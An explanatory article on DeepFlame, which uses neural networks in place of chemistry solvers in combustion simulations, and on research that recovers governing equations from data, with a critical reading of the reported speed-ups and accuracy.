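To simulate a flame, a computer divides space into small cells and moves time forward in short steps. At each step, it updates the speed, pressure, temperature and chemical composition of the gas in every cell. For each chemical species, it has to work out

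change in ρY = flow in and out + diffusion + ω̇,

where ρ is the density of the gas, Y is the species' share of the mass, and ω̇ is the rate at which reactions create or destroy it.

The first two terms are ordinary fluid dynamics. The last takes the most computation, because even a simple fuel burns through dozens of intermediate reactions, which last anywhere from nanoseconds to seconds. A conventional solver has to take tiny steps to follow the fast reactions and run long enough to capture the slow ones. Mathematicians call such equations "stiff". Chemistry usually takes more than 80% of the computing time, according to Mao and colleagues, and can require 100 times as much computation as the fluid dynamics.

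Stiffness also wastes time on large computers. Cells inside the flame need far more computation than cells of cold gas, so the processors handling cold gas finish early and wait for the others.

### How a network replaces the chemistry

DeepFlame solves the fluid dynamics with conventional equations and can use a neural network to compute ω̇. The network takes the temperature, pressure and composition of one cell and predicts how the composition will change over the next microsecond. Each prediction replaces many tiny steps and takes the same time in every cell, and graphics processors (GPUs) can make many predictions at once.

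Before the plan began, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, including Weinan E, had already trained neural networks on the ignition of a fuel with 54 species in its reaction scheme (*A deep learning-based ODE solver for chemical kinetics*, 2020).

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Graphics Processing Unit/Artificial Neural Network-accelerated large-eddy simulation of turbulent combustion*, trained their networks for methane as follows:

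1. They simulated simple one-dimensional flames, using a reaction scheme with 20 species and 85 reactions, and recorded the states of the gas.
2. They altered these states at random, because turbulence produces mixtures that never occur in a simple flame. A species that made up 0.001 of the mass, for example, could end up anywhere between about 0.0005 and 0.002.
3. They used a conventional solver to calculate what each mixture would become after one microsecond. This gave them 518,000 examples.
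4. They trained a separate network for each species, with penalties if the shares of all species did not add up to one or the heat released was wrong.

The species differ greatly in quantity, and the rare ones would tend to have little effect on a network trained on the raw numbers. The researchers converted each share Y to (Y^0.1 − 1)/0.1, which turns 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001 into about −2.1, −5.0 and −6.8. These values are similar enough for a network to handle together. Training took less than two hours on one GPU.

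The method uses physics in the fluid equations, the solver that produced the examples, and the penalties. The penalties discourage the network from breaking conservation laws but do not guarantee that it obeys them.

### Accuracy and speed

In *A comprehensive study on the accuracy and generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied nearly the same method to hydrogen, ethylene and jet fuel. The table compares their ethylene and jet fuel results with the other tests from Chen's group. Each speed-up is relative to the conventional chemistry solver.

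| Study | Fuel | Test | Hardware compared | Speed-up | Accuracy against the conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Hydrogen | Ignition without flow | One GPU and one ordinary processor | About 100 times or more | Close match |
| Li and colleagues | Ethylene, 24 species | Two-dimensional turbulent flames | One GPU and 16 ordinary processors | 11 times | No visible difference in burning rate |
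| Li and colleagues | Jet fuel, 41 species | Two-dimensional turbulent flame | One GPU and 16 ordinary processors | 11.6 times | Burning rate off by up to 7% |
| Zhang, Mao and colleagues | Methane, 20 species | Two laboratory burners | One GPU and 32 processor cores | About 7 times | One trace species about 10% too low |

The speed-ups depend heavily on the hardware being compared. Zhang, Mao and colleagues report a gain of more than 100-fold, but this compares a GPU with a single processor core. The gain was about sevenfold against all 32 cores of an ordinary computing node.

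The networks account for only part of the speedup. In the jet fuel test, the time for chemistry fell from 9 hours to 0.1, and the whole run went from 10.3 hours to 0.89. Eliminating the chemistry entirely would still have left a run of 1.3 hours, so the rest of the calculation must have become faster too. In the burner tests, the fluid dynamics also moved to GPUs, and chemistry still took 60% of the time even with the networks.

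All the accuracy figures measure how closely a network matches the conventional solver, not a real flame. Zhang, Mao and colleagues also had laboratory measurements for a burner at Cambridge. Both the conventional simulation and the network-based one matched these measurements well near the burner, but 40 mm above it, both put the peak temperature 200 K too low. The researchers suspect that the simulated gas recirculated too strongly and drew in too much air, a problem that better chemistry networks would not fix.

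Errors can also build up, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next step. *ChemNODE* (2021), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, noted that networks for chemistry often drift away from the true solution for this reason. The burner results are reassuring because the average temperatures and main species stayed almost identical to those from the conventional solver over a long run.

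### A rocket engine on a supercomputer

The largest test of DeepFlame was a joint project with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) credits eleven NSFC grants, including 92270203 and 92270206. The 2024 paper by Chen's group does not list 92270206, so that grant may belong to the institute's side of the project.

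The project simulated methane burning in oxygen at the pressures found in rocket engines. Under these conditions the fluids are "supercritical", meaning there is no clear difference between liquid and gas, and the usual gas formulas become inaccurate. The researchers therefore used a second kind of network to predict properties such as density and viscosity. They still used conventional equations to describe how the fluid moved.

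The team ran DeepFlame on two supercomputers, Sunway in China and Fugaku in Japan. To make it faster, they rewrote the fluid solver for many-core processors, ran the networks with less precise arithmetic, and replaced a slow function in them with a lookup table. On Sunway, the software handled 618 billion cells in a standard test in which fuel and oxygen burn in a box of swirling fluid. The team's earlier simulation of this kind had about 2 million cells.

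Guo and colleagues describe the new version of DeepFlame as at least 10,000 times faster than the previous state of the art. Most of this speedup comes from using a far bigger computer, with about 38 million cores instead of roughly 1,000. On equal hardware, the improvements made DeepFlame between 3.6 and 8.8 times faster, depending on the machine. The networks now take up most of the running time, between 65% and 87%.

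In the accuracy test, temperatures differed from those of the original DeepFlame by 0.3% on average and 1.5% at most, or up to 64 K. Because the original already used networks, the test shows that the faster code changed the results little, but it doesn't show whether the networks were accurate.

The team also simulated a whole rocket engine with 127 fuel injectors, which the paper presents as the first practical simulation of its kind. This is an impressive demonstration of computing power, but it falls well short of a finished engine study:

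- The engine had about 21 billion cells, or fewer than 170 million per injector. By the paper's own estimate, a fully detailed simulation of the flame behind one injector needs around a trillion.
- The performance tests ran for 100 time steps. At the 10 nanoseconds per step that the team used for its speed measurements, this covers one microsecond. A typical full simulation needs millions of steps.

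DeepFlame could still help engineers choose between designs before they build anything. NSFC's 2026 call requires much more of its aero-engine project, which has to deliver working prototypes.

### How far the flame networks generalize

Li and colleagues used the same training procedure for all three fuels without special tuning, but each fuel needed its own networks. Within one fuel, the networks also worked under some conditions outside their training data. Those for ethylene were trained on flames whose unburnt gas was at 500 K, with between 80% and 120% of the fuel that the available oxygen could burn. They also predicted flame speeds well at 300 K and with fuel levels from 60% to 130%.

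The evidence from the Cambridge burner is a little weaker than it looks. Zhang, Mao and colleagues presented it as proof that their networks were not tailored to one case, but before training they had compared their examples with data from a simulation of that burner and added some missing mixtures of hot products and cool air. This is a sensible way to build a reliable tool, though it makes the burner a less independent test of the networks.

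A trained network can also be used in more than one program. *Solving multiscale dynamical systems by deep learning* (2024), which Xu co-authored, reports using a related chemistry network in DeepFlame and two other flow codes, one written in a different programming language.

Outside chemistry, progress is less certain. DeepModeling emphasizes that DeepFlame is not meant to be general-purpose fluid software. It also expects networks for turbulence to be harder to generalize, because turbulence is affected by scale and by the shape of the surroundings, which makes it unclear how much training data would be enough.

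Some users need DeepFlame without its neural networks. *Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows* (2025) used the software with the conventional chemistry solver to create reference data for testing other AI models. This makes sense because reference data should not contain a network's errors. Citations of DeepFlame are therefore a poor measure of how widely people use its AI.

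DeepFlame combines rules with learning, as the plan calls for, but its networks remain black boxes. An engineer can inspect the fluid equations and check a prediction against the conventional solver, but can't read the reactions from the network's weights. *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) describes a different design, the "chemical reaction neural network", in which each neuron represents one reaction. The network's weights and biases correspond to quantities chemists already use, such as rate constants, so a chemist can recover the whole reaction scheme after training. The first tests of this design involved much smaller problems than a rocket engine.

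### Recovering equations from data

Hao Sun of Renmin University works on a more ambitious kind of explainable AI, in which the computer's output is an equation. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems*, a review by Chen, Lou and colleagues (2026), acknowledges his probable grant from the plan, 92270118. The review's statement of contributions does not list Sun as an author, but it does list a Yang Liu, which is also the name of one of Sun's frequent co-authors. If this is the same person, Liu may be a participant in the grant.

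Sun's work in this field began before the plan. His 2021 paper with Zhao Chen and Yang Liu on learning equations from scarce data, which *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026) cites, indicates the kind of research NSFC would have been funding, but it did not result from the grant.

There are two related problems. In the first, scientists know the equation but have few measurements. They can train a network to satisfy both by minimizing

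L = error on the measurements + w · error in the equation,

where w sets how much the equation counts. The equation fills in what happens between the measurements. Another option is to build known physics into the structure of the network, so that it does not have to learn it. Sun and colleagues did this for processes in which substances react and spread, in a paper that *Discovering physical laws with parallel symbolic enumeration* (2024) cites.

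In the second problem, the equation itself is unknown. Suppose that researchers measure the temperature u along a metal rod as it cools, without knowing the law of heat flow. (This example and its numbers are invented.) They could start with a list of terms that might matter:

u_t = c₁u + c₂u² + c₃u_x + c₄u·u_x + c₅u_xx

Here u_t is how fast the temperature changes over time, u_x is how steeply it changes along the rod, and u_xx is how sharply its curve bends. A first fit to the data might give

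u_t = 0.01u + 0.00u² − 0.02u_x + 0.01u·u_x + 0.96u_xx.

If the terms are on comparable scales, the first four contribute almost nothing. The computer drops them and fits the last one again, which gives

u_t = 0.98u_xx.

This is the heat equation. It means that a hot spot cools fastest where the temperature curve bends most sharply.

Estimating u_t and u_xx is difficult in practice because small measurement errors cause large errors in first derivatives and even larger ones in second derivatives. A neural network can help by fitting a smooth curve through the data. In the 2021 paper, Sun and his co-authors trained such a network while searching for the equation, so that each process could improve the other.

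A fixed list of terms only works if it includes the right ones. *Symbolic physics learner* (Sun and colleagues, 2023), which *FoundPDE* (2026) cites, addresses this by building formulas symbol by symbol. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. The program tries many possible continuations and spends more time on those that have led to good results. This lets it find formulas that nobody put on a list, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly with the length of the formula.

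An equation found in this way is explainable in a stronger sense than a flame network. A physicist can check its units, see what it predicts in extreme cases, and compare it with known laws. The network that smoothed the data may still be a black box, but nobody needs it once the equation has been tested. NSFC's 2025 project on the strength of metals calls for formulas of this kind.

A readable equation can still be wrong, because several formulas may fit the same measurements equally well, especially if the data cover a narrow range. If the rod also loses heat to the air but the experiment is too short to show it, the computer may drop the term for that loss, and the equation will fail over longer periods. The best test is a new experiment under different conditions.

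Equation discovery could in principle work for any system that follows compact mathematical laws, from fluids to animal populations, which makes it more general than DeepFlame, whose networks apply only to combustion. But it is unlikely to succeed if an important quantity was never measured, and the search normally starts again for each new system. *FoundPDE* instead uses a single generative foundation model to discover such equations.
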